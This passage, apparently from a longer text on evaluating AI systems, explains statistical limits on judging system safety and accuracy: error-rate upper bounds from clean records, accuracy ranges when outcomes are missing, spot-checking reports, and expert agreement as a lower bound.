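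When fatal errors are rare, a clean record is limited evidence of safety. If a system handles n representative cases without a fatal error, the 95% upper limit on its fatal error rate is about 3/n, because a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of such a record. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a fatal error. Staged emergencies can reveal failures much sooner, but they don't show how often those failures would occur in ordinary use.

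When outcomes are missing for some cases, the evaluator can report a range for the system's accuracy. If she knows the outcomes of 80% of cases and the system was right in 90% of those, its overall accuracy is between 72% and 92%. She can narrow this range only by making assumptions about the remaining cases, which are often unlike the others, as with the moles that nobody biopsied.

Even if nobody will ever observe the outcome, an evaluator can check parts of the work. She can check whether the sources cited in a research report exist and support its claims, and whether its calculations are correct. She can also plant known errors in a set of reports and count how many a judge finds. A system that passes these checks may still have chosen an unimportant question or drawn a poor conclusion. Blind comparisons can show that a panel of researchers prefers the new reports, but that preference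 is only partial evidence of quality.

Agreement with experts can also set a minimum for a system's accuracy, given an assumption about how often the experts are right. If each question has one right answer and the experts are right on at least 90% of questions, then by the bound given earlier, a system that agrees with them on 97% is right on at least 87%. Readers who trust the experts less can replace the assumed 90% with their own figure. This minimum holds even if the developer trained the system on agreement, as long as the agreement rate comes from new questions typical of the system's use. But agreement can't show that the system is better than the experts, because that requires somebody to identify cases where the experts were wrong.
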